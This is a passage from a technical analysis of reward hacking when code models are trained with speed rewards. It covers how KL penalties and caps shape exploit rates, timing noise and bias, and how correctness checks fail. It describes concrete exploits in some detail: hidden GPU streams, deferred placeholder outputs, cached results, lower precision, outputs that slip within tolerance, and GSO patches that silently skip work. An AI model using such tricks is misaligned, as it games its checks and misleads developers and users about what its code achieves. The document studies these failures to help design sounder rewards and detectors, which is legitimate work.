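The table shows the resulting share of exploits. It includes two caps, which replace any speedup above a limit with the limit itself.

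| Reward | Exploit's score | Honest score | Share of exploits, β = 1 | Share of exploits, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, no cap | 18 | 1.5 | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| Speed, capped at 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.045% | 99.7% |
| Speed, capped at 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Pass/fail | 1 | 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Without a cap on the reward, an exploit that the model wrote once in 10,000 samples becomes almost the only program it writes. Capping the reward at 3 prevents this when β is 1, but not when β is 0.1. Under the pass/fail reward, the model still writes the exploit once in 10,000 samples.

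The exploit makes up half of the policy's output when the difference in reward, divided by β, equals log(9,999), or about 9.2. It makes up more than half at any β below 1.8 without a cap, and at any β below 0.16 with the cap at 3. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) proves a general version of this result for strategies, meaning groups of answers that training reinforces together. Once the gap between the best and second-best strategy is large enough relative to β, the best policy puts nearly all its probability on the best strategy.

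The threshold for β depends much less on the exploit's starting probability than on the reward. If the exploit were a hundred times rarer, at one in a million, the threshold without a cap would fall by only a third, from 1.8 to 1.2, while halving the reward gap would halve it. Making exploits harder to find therefore changes the best policy little, although it may well delay when training first samples one. At a probability of 0.0001, an exploit appears about once in 1,250 groups of eight.

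### Why developers cannot simply raise β

A β of 1 is high by current standards. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compares values from 0.001 to 0.3, and some developers drop the penalty altogether. At a β of 0.001, an exploit that appears faster than the honest kernels by just 0.01 would grow from 0.01% to 69% of the output.

A strong penalty also holds back legitimate improvement. Under the best policy at β = 1, the odds of producing a kernel with a speedup of 2 rather than 1.5 are only 1.65 times what they were at the start. At β = 0.1, they are 148 times as high. A developer who raises β to keep a capped exploit rare therefore gives up most of the improvement the speed reward was meant to produce. In the experiments just mentioned, the model trained with the highest β, 0.3, solved only 21% of problems within eight tries in one set of tasks, against 82% with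 a method that replayed earlier solutions. In another set, it did slightly better than replay, so the harm depends on the task.

Without a KL penalty, training for longer has the same effect as weakening the penalty would. In a simple model of training, each step multiplies every program's probability by exp(ηR), where η is a small step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After n steps, this gives the formula above with β = 1/(nη). In the example, the uncapped exploit makes up half the output when nη is 0.56, and the exploit capped at 3 does so when nη is 6.1, so the cap delays this point by a factor of eleven but doesn't prevent it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this kind of concentration to the goal of maximizing expected reward itself, which a KL penalty can counteract but not remove.

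GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which complicates the calculation. Haldar, Mei and colleagues show in *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) that, with very large groups and no limit on step size, the standardized reward replaces the raw one in the exponent. If honest speedups have a standard deviation of 0.5 and exploits are still rare, this is equivalent to halving β. With the cap at 3 and β = 1, the exploit's share would then be 0.2% instead of 0.045%. An uncapped exploit raises the standard deviation as it spreads, which slows its spread. But as *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) points out, the standard deviation shrinks again once a single output dominates, and the penalty then counts for less relative to the reward. The table's percentages are therefore only a rough guide to GRPO's behaviour.

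### Bounded rewards and tied rewards

The pass/fail reward and the speed reward capped at 3 are both bounded, yet they lead to opposite results at β = 0.1. The difference is that the pass/fail reward gives honest work and the exploit the same score. The difference in the exponent is therefore zero, and no choice of β changes the odds between them. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, describe this as a drawback, because a rare but correct answer can never become as likely as a common one. The same property prevents a rare exploit from becoming common.

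A ceiling therefore gives full protection only if honest work can reach it. The cap at 1.5 in the table protects as well as the pass/fail reward because the honest kernels already score 1.5. Whether honest work can reach a ceiling depends heavily on the reference program used to measure speedup. In *AMDKernelVault* (2026), a system for AMD's graphics processors, the bonus for a speedup of s is 0.375 × (log₂ s)², capped at 1.5. A speedup of 4 earns the full bonus, but a speedup of 1.5 earns only 0.13. Typical speedups during training stay well below the cap, so an exploit could still score far more than honest work. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) sets its ceiling at a speedup of 16, but its reference is a sequential program on an ordinary processor, which honest GPU kernels may well beat by a factor of 16 on highly parallel tasks.

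Tying the scores removes the reward for making a kernel faster once it reaches the ceiling. With a cap at 1.5, speedups of 1.5 and 2 earn the same reward, as would the genuine speedup of 64 in CUDA-L1. Kwa and colleagues raise a similar objection to clipping a stock-trading agent's profits, because the agent would then have no incentive to consider huge gains or losses.

A pass/fail reward also favors an exploit when nothing else passes the task's tests. At β = 0.1, an exploit that starts at a probability of 0.0001 then grows to 69% of the output. A score that gives 1 to any correct kernel faster than the reference has the same weakness on tasks where no legitimate kernel beats PyTorch.

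Even a perfect tie protects less in practice than in the formula, which assumes that the model can represent any distribution over programs. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) trained a tiny model to write three-token sequences whose first and last tokens match. Nine sequences pass this test, and all earn the same reward. But the model could see only the previous token, so it couldn't spread its output over all nine without also writing many that fail. With β = 0.1, it put 97% of its probability on a single sequence of three identical tokens. A real model might similarly favour a short exploit over complicated honest kernels because the exploit passes more consistently.

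## Why a runtime is a measurement and not a property of the code

The formulas so far write the reward as R(z), as if each program z had one fixed score. For a pass/fail reward this is nearly true. A program that sorts lists correctly on one computer normally does so on any other, so its test result repeats. Exceptions include a kernel whose rounding error is close to the tolerance and a program that finishes close to a time limit. A runtime depends on the program, but also on the processor, the contents of its caches, the other work on the machine, and when the clock starts and stops. The same kernel can therefore earn different speed rewards from one run to the next, and some kernels can raise theirs by interfering with the timing.

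### What else the clock picks up

Processors change their clock speed while they run. *What Irregularity Costs* (2026), a comparison of programming languages on a GPU, recorded a rise in clock frequency from 1,575 to 2,842 MHz within one session. A kernel limited by computation would run 1.8 times as fast at the end of that session as at the start, so a harness that timed the reference first and an identical candidate later could report that difference as a speedup.

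The measured runtime also depends on where the clock is. In the same study, timing single launches from the main processor included the roughly 130 microseconds that processor took to wake up after the GPU had finished. This delay made the slowest runs of one program look four times as long, although the kernel's own runtime had not changed. An extra 130 microseconds adds 6.5% to the reading for a 2-millisecond kernel and more than doubles it for a 0.1-millisecond kernel.

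Chambon and colleagues describe both kinds of error with one formula:

t_measured = t × (1 + m) + a

A measured runtime can include errors proportional to the runtime, such as those caused by a slower clock frequency, and errors of fixed size, such as a scheduling delay. Fixed errors distort short runs the most. One team trained models on competitive-programming problems whose original tests took 0.09 seconds on average, while the state of the test servers could shift readings by about 0.05 seconds. The team had to generate larger tests before they could learn much about the code from its runtime. Pass/fail rewards have the same problem when they depend on tight time limits. In a simulation with short tests and fixed errors of about 0.1 seconds, even the best possible time limit identified the faster of two programs only about 55% of the time when one was 20% slower.

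Other work on the machine can hide differences in speed between programs. When Chambon and colleagues reran unchanged code on the machines that were also doing the training, its speed ranking among human solutions moved by 41 percentile points on average. On a separate cluster that isolated each run, it moved by about 3 points. Measurements on this cluster still drifted over time, so they corrected for the cluster's state and discarded samples more than 30 training steps old.

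Settings outside the source code can affect a program's speed more than the code does. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerate Bench*, ran one unchanged version of GROMACS, a molecular simulation program, under different build and runtime settings. Its speed ranged from 0.29 to 2.12 times the baseline. With the settings held fixed, the benchmark's 32 unmodified programs scored between 0.92 and 1.02 against their own baselines, so noise was small on most tasks.

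A simple check on a harness is to time the reference against itself, which should give a speedup of 1. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) did this for 577 kernel tasks in *KernelAudit*, on a shared machine whose clock frequency could vary. In 394 cases the readings were too unstable to support any speedup figure. In 82 of these, the confidence interval excluded 1, so the check found a difference between two copies of the same program. Short runs failed most often. Only 17% of references under 0.5 milliseconds passed, compared with 61% of those between 2 and 10 milliseconds. The 2-millisecond matrix task would be among the easier ones to time, yet about two in five references in that range failed the check. Results would presumably be much better on a dedicated GPU with a locked frequency.

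### Errors that repeat

Noise varies from run to run, so averaging reduces it. In *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009) demonstrated a kind of error that averaging does not reduce. They tested whether a compiler's highest optimization level, O3, makes programs faster than the next level down, O2. They varied the total size of the environment variables, which are text settings that the operating system passes to every program, and the order in which the linker joins the compiled files into one program. Neither of these set-up details should affect the answer.

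Both details changed the conclusion. Lengthening an environment variable that no program used could make O3 appear to slow down lbm, a fluid simulation, by 12% or speed it up by 9%. For perlbench, a benchmark built on the Perl language, the measured speedup ranged from 0.92 to 1.10 depending on link order. Environment variables sit in memory next to the program's working data, so a longer variable shifts that data to different addresses, and the processor handles some addresses faster than others. When the researchers fixed the starting address of the working data, the effect of the variables disappeared for every program except perlbench.

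Each set-up gave nearly the same result on every repetition, so running the experiment a thousand times in one set-up would only have made a researcher more confident in a wrong answer. Mytkowicz and colleagues call this measurement bias and recommend varying the set-up. Across 484 combinations of link order and environment size, O3 made perlbench 0.7% faster, give or take 0.3%. They also reviewed 88 papers with experimental evaluations from leading conferences and found none that dealt adequately with the problem, although the median speedup those papers reported was only 10%.

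The bias also appeared on a simulated processor, where changing the link order moved one program's measured speedup between 0.8 and 1.1. Simulation, which Ramasubramanian and colleagues used for their speed reward, therefore removes noise but not necessarily bias. This could matter in reinforcement learning because every candidate program has its own memory layout, so a useless edit might shift the layout favourably and earn a small, repeatable reward on the training machine.

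### Replaying 740 speedups on four kinds of machine

*Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how well accepted speedups survive a change of hardware. It used GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency, three benchmarks in which coding agents try to speed up real software projects. Each task comes with a reference patch, a code change that made the project faster when the benchmark's creators measured it. Chen and colleagues replayed all 740 reference patches three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine, two with Intel processors and two with AMD, released between 2019 and 2025. All four had 64 virtual processors and 256 gigabytes of memory.

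They applied two standards, and a patched program had to meet them in every replay. Under the weaker standard, it only had to run faster than the original. Under the stronger one, it had to satisfy the benchmark's own entry rule. GSO normally requires a speedup of at least 1.2 on each test. SWE-Perf requires a statistically supported gain of more than 5%. SWE-fficiency requires the average time saved to exceed twice the standard deviation of the patched program's runtime.

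| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference patches | 102 | 140 | 498 |
| Faster than the original in all replays | 91 | 48 | 470 |
| Valid by the benchmark's own rule in all replays | 39 | 11 | 411 |
| Median change in runtime | −54.2% | −0.03% | −56.0% |
| Median variation between replays (percentage points) | 3.8 | 1.4 | 2.4 |

Of the 740 replayed patches, only 461 kept their status as valid speedups. Failed runs explain little of this drop, since all but six patches completed every replay with a usable score. Most of those six failed for reasons such as a missing dependency.

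SWE-Perf did worst, although its timings varied least, because its gains were so small. The typical variation between replays was 43 times the typical gain, compared with less than a tenth of the gain on the other two benchmarks. Part of this difference comes from SWE-Perf's score, which counts only the gain that a statistical test supports and so probably understates the raw improvement. Chen and colleagues suggest that the workloads also contribute, because SWE-Perf times a project's existing unit tests, whereas the other two benchmarks use workloads chosen to show a difference in speed.

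Requiring a patch to pass all twelve replays is strict, since one that met its benchmark's rule 95% of the time would pass all twelve only 54% of the time. The low counts therefore do not mean that most of the GSO patches are useless. Some failures may also reflect real differences between processors, because an optimization can help on one chip and hurt on another. Even then, the speedup depends on both the program and the machine. People wrote these patches with no incentive to mislead a timer, so the replay shows that speed scores can be unstable even when nobody is trying to game them.

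### How picking the best rewards luck

Noise does more harm once a system selects programs by their measured speed. Suppose 64 programs all take exactly 2 milliseconds, and each reading has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5%. The readings average 2 milliseconds, but the lowest of the 64 will be about 2.34 standard deviations below that, at 1.77 milliseconds. The program with that reading appears about 12% faster than the rest, although it is no different. The false gain grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 7% for the best of 8 to 16% for the best of 1,000.

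*Blind Random Search with Noisy Measurements* (2026) describes the same effect in a search that accepts a candidate whenever it measures better than the current solution. Measurement errors in a candidate's favor make it more likely to be accepted, so the errors of accepted candidates no longer average zero.

This affects a weight update less than it affects a search. A timing error unrelated to a program's text is as likely to lower the program's probability as to raise it, so over many samples the errors mostly cancel and only slow learning. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which enlarges noise as it does any small difference. Among eight equally fast kernels, the one with the luckiest timing gets an advantage of about 1.6 on average, however small the noise.

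A system that stores its best-scoring programs accumulates lucky measurements. Two studies show the size of this effect in similar searches, though they scored language-model agents on tasks instead of timing code. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), a search repeatedly edited the software around an agent and kept versions that scored higher. Three versions that scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 when selected scored 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when measured again. In another run, one lucky score set the standard so high that the search rejected the next eight candidates. The searches in *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) recorded gains of 6.9 to 9.0 percentage points while running. Careful re-evaluation put the true change between a gain of 0.4 points and a loss of 3.2 points.

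An agent's success rate over a sample of attempts is noisy, just as a runtime is. But a single program normally gets the same result each time it runs on a fixed set of tests, so choosing among programs by their test results does not favour those that happened to get a lucky measurement. It can still favour programs that pass only because the tests are weak.

Averaging over n independent runs divides this noise by √n, so a hundred runs reduce 5% noise to 0.5%, and the best of 64 equally fast programs then looks only 1.2% faster than it is. Measuring the winner again gives an unbiased estimate of its speed. Both methods require independent errors, but a clock frequency that drifts between candidates can distort all hundred runs of one candidate in the same direction.

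### CUDA-L1's precautions and the loophole they would miss

Li, Wang and colleagues took unusual care over noise when they trained CUDA-L1, whose example-based prompts came up earlier. They trained it in three stages and rewarded speed only in the third. They first fine-tuned a language model on working CUDA programs. The model then wrote its own programs and trained on those that ran and gave correct outputs, which amounts to a pass/fail reward. After these two stages, it produced working programs for 247 of KernelBench's 250 tasks, and 175 of them were more than 1% faster than the reference. Throughout, a program counted as correct if its outputs matched the reference's on 1,000 random inputs, instead of KernelBench's five.

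They noticed that the measured runtime of an identical program varied considerably, and adopted seven precautions for the speed reward:

1. Each evaluation had a GPU to itself, since sharing added noise even when the GPU seemed almost idle.
2. Every round ran both the reference and the candidate, in random order, so that neither always benefited from a warmed-up processor.
3. The rounds continued for 30 minutes per candidate, which allowed between tens of thousands and a million of them.
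4. The harness divided the measured speedups into seven buckets, averaged each, and discarded the evaluation if the variance between buckets exceeded 0.005.
5. The reward was the median of the seven averages, which a few extreme readings can hardly move.
6. The harness rounded speedups towards 1, so that 1.118 became 1.11 and 0.992 became 1.00.
7. Unusually large speedups had to hold up on a second GPU of the same type.

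With 10,000 independent rounds, an error of 5% per round shrinks to 0.05%, so this protocol protects very well against random noise.

In the initial implementation, however, 82 of the 250 generated programs exploited a timing loophole. A GPU can process several queues of work, called streams, at the same time, but KernelBench recorded the start and end times only on the main stream. The programs created additional streams and ran their computation there, so the clock stopped before the work was done. The harness then waited for all streams to finish before checking the output, so the output was still correct when checked. This produced an apparent overall speedup of 18× with no real gain in performance.

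Li, Wang and colleagues do not state whether all seven precautions were already in force at that point, but none would have exposed the trick, because neither repeated runs nor a second GPU removes an error that is the same every time. If a kernel for the matrix task really takes 2 milliseconds and the harness fails to count 1.89 of them, the average settles at 0.11 milliseconds, for a speedup of 18. Running for 30 minutes only makes that figure more precise, and the variance check passes because the buckets give similar times.

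A policy cannot learn to write programs that get favorable timing noise if that noise is unrelated to the program's text. But the timing error in this exploit depends on a few lines that create a stream, and reinforcement can make those lines more common.

Li, Wang and colleagues report that telling the model not to exploit the timer was not enough, so they changed the measurement. The corrected harness makes the main stream wait for all the others before it records the end time. They also clipped the rewards. But programs could move work outside the timed interval in other ways. GitHub users found programs that returned a placeholder object instead of the answer and did the multiplication only when the correctness check read the object, after the clock had stopped.

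Timing a program repeatedly protects against noise, but it can also let the program cheat. A program that runs a hundred times on the same input can compute the answer once, store it and return the stored copy on the other 99 runs. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another kernel benchmark, reports that optimizing agents exploited its timing loop in this way and also hid work from its timers. Its harness now clears the GPU's cache before every timed run and moves the inputs to a new memory address each time, so that a program can't recognize them by their location.

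### Tests can be tampered with too

One could object that these problems aren't specific to speed. Tests also run in a harness, and generated code that shares a process with the harness can interfere with the output comparison as easily as with the clock. The kernel described earlier passed without any timing tricks, because the reference's answer was still in memory.

The objection is right about the output check, but the speed reward, C × (t_ref / t), depends on both that check and the clock. It can therefore be exploited by any trick that makes a wrong program pass, and also by tricks that shorten the measured time, which gain nothing under a pass/fail reward. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Huawei's AI processors, treats timer tampering separately from faked outputs and has separate defences against it. Better tests would not stop CUDA-L1's stream exploit, because its outputs were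 correct.

Outputs are also easier to protect than runtimes. A harness can copy the output to a separate process or machine and compare it there with code that the candidate never touched. If the comparison turns out to be faulty, a developer can repeat it on the saved output. A runtime has to be measured while the candidate is running, usually on the same hardware, and a developer who doubts a measurement has to run the program again.

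Developers have checked timing less than outputs. Li, Song and colleagues compared six programs for validating generated kernels, and all six checked outputs, but only one checked timing. Their audit of 716 kernels, 241 of them from CUDA-L1, found no timing violations, although more than half failed on other grounds. This is only weak evidence that timing exploits are uncommon in published kernels, because the audit's test for hidden streams missed the one example the researchers had planted, and developers may well have removed such kernels before publication. The audit also provides little evidence about how often exploits appear during training, when nobody has yet closed the loophole.

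A harness can run the clock in a process the kernel cannot alter. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) installs the generated kernel in a complete AI framework and has a separate process time each request from submission to response. Work on any stream delays the response, so the stream exploit no longer works. However, this method makes speedups harder to detect. If a kernel accounts for a tenth of the time a request takes, making it twice as fast shortens the request by only 5%, and the harness needs many more runs to distinguish that gain from noise.

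## Why the correctness check gives way when speed is paid for

Even when the clock is accurate, a program can get a false speedup by doing less work than the task requires. The correctness gate should catch such programs, but it checks only part of what a program does, and the unchecked part affects the two rewards differently.

### Untested work costs time

Suppose a function has to handle a rare kind of input that no test includes. Under the pass/fail reward, a program that handles it and a program that doesn't both get 1, so training favors neither. Under a speed reward, the extra code takes time, so the program without it gets a slightly higher reward. A speed reward therefore favors removing any computation that can be dropped without failing a test.

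A speed reward selects for errors that make a program faster, but not every error that passes the tests saves time. In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) wrote nine faulty kernels containing mistakes that language models are known to make, such as leaving out a factor of 0.5. All nine pass the usual kind of check, which compares outputs at one fixed shape. But skipping one multiplication saves almost no time, so neither a speed reward nor a pass/fail reward would favour that kernel much over a correct one.

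### How often a shortcut has to pass

A shortcut that sometimes fails the gate can still earn more on average than honest work. Suppose an honest kernel always passes and has a speedup of h, while a shortcut passes with probability p and has a measured speedup of s. The shortcut's expected reward is p × s, so it beats the honest kernel if

p > h / s

If a shortcut has a measured speedup of 18 and an honest kernel that always passes the correctness check has a speedup of 1.5, the shortcut earns more on average once it passes more than 1/12 of the time. If speedups are capped at 3, it has to pass more than half the time. Under the pass/fail reward, both programs earn 1 when they pass, so the shortcut can never earn more on average than the honest kernel.

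The formula also covers partial shortcuts. Removing a fraction f of a kernel's runtime multiplies its speedup by 1/(1 − f), which raises the expected reward if the kernel still passes with a probability above 1 − f. Removing half the runtime raises the expected reward if the kernel passes more than half the time, but removing 5% does so only if it passes more than 95% of the time.

GRPO changes these thresholds because it divides by the standard deviation. In a group of eight with seven honest kernels at 1.5 and one shortcut, the shortcut's advantage is +2.65 if it passes and −2.65 if it fails, whatever its measured speedup, so it breaks even at a pass rate of one half. On raw rewards, a shortcut measured at 18 breaks even at 1/12, while one that raises the speedup from 1.5 to 1.6 has to pass 94% of the time. GRPO is therefore stricter on the large shortcut but much more lenient on small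 ones. With a leave-one-out baseline and no division, the threshold for the large shortcut is again 1/12. Under pass/fail rewards, the shortcut's advantage is 0 when it passes and −2.65 when it fails, so it never gains.

The pass/fail reward loses this protection when honest attempts often fail. If honest kernels pass only one time in ten, a shortcut that passes more often than that earns more under pass/fail too. Under the speed reward, a shortcut measured at 18 would need to pass far less often, only once in 120 attempts.

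A shortcut that gives a wrong answer on a fraction e of inputs passes n independent random tests with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. The table combines this probability with the thresholds for raw rewards, again assuming an honest kernel that always passes with a speedup of 1.5.

| Reward | Pass rate at which the shortcut breaks even | Share of wrong answers at break-even, 5 test inputs | Share of wrong answers at break-even, 1,000 test inputs |
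|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, shortcut measured at 18 | 8.3% | 39% | 0.25% |
| Speed, capped at 3 | 50% | 13% | 0.07% |
| Pass/fail | 100% | 0% | 0% |

KernelBench tests each kernel on five inputs, so a kernel that is wrong on more than a third of all inputs can still have a higher expected reward than a correct one. Testing on more random inputs helps a great deal, but it doesn't expose errors that occur only at another shape or that are smaller than the tolerance.

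### What a numerical tolerance lets through

The matrix task happens to be hard to cheat on by skipping work. If its inputs follow a standard normal distribution, leaving out one of the 131,072 products changes an output entry by about 0.6 on average. The tolerance for an entry of 300 is about 0.3, and all 65,536 entries have to match, so a kernel that skips part of the sum will fail.

The correctness check is much weaker on other tasks. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, found that an all-zero output passes KernelBench's check on 4 of the 60 tasks they examined. One is softmax, which turns each row of numbers into positive fractions that sum to 1. Each row has 393,216 entries, so a typical correct value is about 0.0000025. The tolerance for the 16-bit number format they used was 0.01, about four thousand times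 larger, so zeros count as close enough.

Two of the kernels in Agarwal and colleagues' experiments exploited this. One split each row into 384 chunks and applied softmax to each chunk, so its rows summed to 384 instead of 1. It scored 1.74, and they regarded it as their best result for two days. The other wrote only 0.3% of its output and scored 283. They investigated it only because such a speedup was physically impossible. KernelBench's separate check for cheating missed both kernels because it looks for calls to library functions, and they made none.

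These kernels came from ordinary sampling, without any training on speed. Two cases in 879 evaluations is about one in 440, although both involved the same task. By the break-even formula, a shortcut measured at 283 would beat an honest kernel measured at 1.5 on average if it passed more than once in 189 attempts. The flaw in the tolerance lets it pass nearly every time.

Softmax also appears in *Case Study*, which the kernel-optimization company Wafer published in January 2026. Wafer's agent combined a matrix multiplication, a random dropout step and a softmax in one kernel for an AMD graphics processor, and the harness measured a speedup of 104.89 times. The kernel had requested 65,792 bytes of fast shared memory, 256 more than the chip provides, but AMD's software launched it without reporting an error. The kernel then read uninitialized memory and returned garbage after 0.02 milliseconds.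 With 16,384 entries per row, correct values were around 0.00006, so the garbage fell within the correctness check's tolerance of 0.001.

Wafer's existing defences ran each kernel several times to look for hidden streams, but they compared only the timings and discarded the outputs. The company added a check that identical inputs produce bit-identical outputs. This catches the faulty kernel because the contents of uninitialized memory change between runs. It would not catch a kernel that always returns zeros. Nothing suggests that the agent exceeded the memory limit on purpose, but a speed reward would still reinforce the mistake, giving it about seventy times the reward of a correct kernel at 1.5.

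Li, Wang and colleagues tested CUDA-L1's programs on 1,000 inputs because they had found five insufficient. Some programs still passed in a few cases by returning results computed for earlier inputs. These programs stored each result under the memory address of its input and returned it whenever a later input occupied the same address. They passed when the old result was within the tolerance for the new input. This is most likely on tasks like the large softmax, where the correct outputs for any two inputs are nearly the same. Other programs reduced the batch size or other dimensions that the task specified, and so had less to compute.

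Computing in lower numerical precision is a less extreme way to use the tolerance. A GPU computes much faster with 16-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones, and the rounding errors may be small enough to pass the check. This was the most common exploit in *SOL-ExecBench*. The benchmark's checks rejected 589 submissions (14.5% of the total), and 259 of these had computed in lower precision and converted the result back. Under a pass/fail reward, lower precision would only have made these kernels more likely to fail.

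### How much the usual check misses

Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, measured how many accepted kernels fail a stricter check. They tested 2,638 kernels, each with a recorded speedup, from a set of training examples published with Dr. Kernel. The tests used other shapes, number formats and extreme values, and checked whether repeated runs gave the same output. They found at least one violation in 62.1% of the kernels. KernelBench's usual check accepted 1,487 kernels that the stricter check rejected, and rejected only 14 that the stricter check accepted.

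The headline figure depends on what one expects of a kernel. The most common failure was returning an ordinary number where the PyTorch reference returns infinity or "not a number" (a marker for undefined results), which a developer might not mind. With that test excluded, 42.9% of kernels still had a violation, although some of those violations depend on the choice of tolerance. With the test still excluded, 8.7% had a failure that would remain at any tolerance.

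One kernel in the audit shows how a failure can also be the source of the speedup. It multiplied matrices 4.04 times as fast as the reference, but it wrote its result to the same memory on every call, overwriting the previous result. A harness that checks one output at a time does not detect this, but a program that needs two results at once would get wrong data. Most of the other violations may not have saved any time, so the audit measures how loose the check is, not how strongly speed rewards encourage exploiting it.

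It isn't always clear what work a task requires. In KernelBench-Verified, Zhang and colleagues reviewed six suspicious kernels by hand and judged two legitimate because they were only specialized for the shapes the task had fixed. Another kernel took a shortcut that worked only because all the test inputs were positive. The prompt had included the code that generated the inputs. When the researchers removed it and generated the kernels again, none of the new kernels exploited the weaknesses found earlier.

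### Exploits in real software projects

GSO, one of the benchmarks in the replay study described earlier, counts an agent's patch as a success if it passes the correctness tests and achieves at least 95% of a human expert's speedup. The prompt, which Epoch AI's *GSO* page reproduces, tells the model to keep the software functionally equivalent and not to optimize for the specific inputs it can see.

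Shetty and Jain (2025) built HackDetector to find patches that violated these instructions. For each patch, it collects the relevant tests, the expert's patch, the model's patch and a rubric for telling real improvements from benchmark gaming. GPT-5 then judges several times, independently, whether the patch is an exploit, and the system takes the majority verdict. Shetty and Jain tuned the system and its rubric by checking hundreds of detected exploits by hand.

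On average, the detector judged about 30% of the attempts by recent models to be exploits. The correctness tests caught many of them, but 18% of all attempts were exploits that passed. At the benchmark's strict speed threshold, the rate fell to between 1% and 5%, because most were too crude to match an expert's speedup. A graded speed reward has no such threshold, so it would also give credit to exploits that were only somewhat faster than the original code. These figures depend on one model's judgement, and the boundary between an exploit and a narrow optimization can be ambiguous.

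One of the study's cases comes from Datasets, a library for handling machine-learning data. A user can select rows by listing their numbers. If the numbers are consecutive, the library can copy the rows as one block, which is about a hundred times faster than collecting them individually. It must first check whether they are consecutive. The expert's patch compares the whole list with a counter. Claude Sonnet 4.5's version checks only the first, middle and last numbers.

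Given the list 0, 1, 2, 7, 4, this version finds 0, 2 and 4 where it expects them and returns rows 0 to 4, with row 3 in place of row 7 and no error message. The tests covered consecutive, reversed and random lists, and more random lists would hardly have helped. If the numbers come from a table of 1,000 rows, the middle and last entries each match by chance at most about once in a thousand lists, so the shortcut fails on roughly one random list in a million. A thousand random tests would have about a 0.1% chance of finding the error. But a user could easily trigger it by changing one entry in a consecutive range.

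The second case concerns Pydantic, a library that checks the structure of data. It lets programmers create specialized versions of a general data model and registers each new version so that Python's pickle module can save and reload objects of that type. To find the right place for the registration, Pydantic inspected the entire chain of function calls every time it created a version, which was slow. The developer changed the code to look up only the one call it needed, whereas a Gemini model deleted the registration altogether.

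Creating a version became almost instant, but saving its objects with pickle now fails. The benchmark's tests passed because none of them tried to save one. Saving fails every time, but testing the same function on more inputs would never reveal this; someone has to think of testing a different function. Under a pass/fail reward, deleting the registration code would have earned no extra reward, so the code would probably have stayed.

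### GSO results from 2026

Newer models score much higher on GSO. Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO* page lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 44% and GPT-5.5 at 40%, compared with 12.5% for o3, but these scores don't deduct exploits. *PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports scores before and after deducting exploits, using GSO's detector combined with one from SWE-fficiency. GPT-5.1 in a standard agent program matched the experts on 21 of 102 tasks, and one of those successes was an exploit. PerfAgent is a loop that measures each patch, asks the model to make it faster, and keeps the fastest one that passes. In this loop, the same model matched the experts on 45 tasks, and five of those successes were exploits.

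Exploits therefore made up 5% of the successes in one case and 11% in the other. The counts are small and come from single runs, but they fit the expectation that repeated pressure for speed leads to more shortcuts. For Kimi K2, a weaker open model, the detectors rejected six of ten successes in the standard agent program.

Test results did little to prevent exploits. In a simpler version of the loop, the model received only its timings, and 91% of its patches were correct. When it also received the results of the project's own tests, that share rose to 96%, but four successes were exploits in both versions.

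In one exploit that Deng and colleagues found on SWE-fficiency, the task was to speed up the display of large arrays in xarray, a data-analysis library. When an array was very large, the agent's patch formatted only its first and last rows. The timed workload used such arrays and the correctness tests didn't, so the tests never ran the faulty code. This can happen in any harness that times code on large inputs and checks it on small ones, which is a natural choice because large inputs make tests slow.

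### The cost of closing the gap

Better checks would remove many of these opportunities, and some take little compute. For the softmax kernels, Agarwal and colleagues propose measuring the error relative to the size of the correct output, counting how much of the output the kernel wrote, and confirming that each row sums to 1. Any one of these checks catches both of their faulty kernels. Sarkar's method tests each kernel with 30 random shapes and deliberately includes awkward sizes. It caught all nine faulty kernels and accepted all fifteen correct ones. One faulty softmax kernel passed all ten tests with regular shapes but failed six out of ten with awkward ones. But someone has to describe the valid inputs of every operation, and each extra test takes GPU time on every sample during training.

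Tightening the tolerance eventually rejects correct kernels too. In a follow-up study by Sarkar that Shah and Shrestha describe, tolerances fitted to each operation raised the share of errors caught from 73% to 82%, but also raised the number of correct kernels rejected from 0 to 20 out of 1,882. In large software projects, the difficulty is the number of tests. The pandas library, which accounts for most of the SWE-fficiency tasks in Deng and colleagues' study, has about 165,000 usable tests per task. PerfAgent runs only the tests that the patch affects, but there are still about 32,000 of these on average, and its selection method doesn't track non-Python code.

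Some developers add a reviewer to the tests. In *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5 with a correctness gate and a reward that depended on speed. They found six kinds of exploit, including kernels that only added zeros to a result PyTorch had already computed. Their outputs were correct, so no output test could have caught them. The team added a program that checks whether the code can reach a custom kernel, and had another copy of GPT-5 judge what remained. The judge requires an extra model call for each new kernel that reaches it, and it can make mistakes.

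A proof that a kernel is equivalent to its reference would cover every input. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) presents Volta, the first tool to check this for GPU kernels. Volta never accepts a kernel that isn't equivalent, and for a defined class of kernels, including many matrix multiplications and convolutions, it can always determine whether the kernel is equivalent. Outside that class, it may fail to prove that a correct kernel is equivalent. A training reward that requires a proof would give such a kernel 0, which might steer the model away from unusual optimizations.

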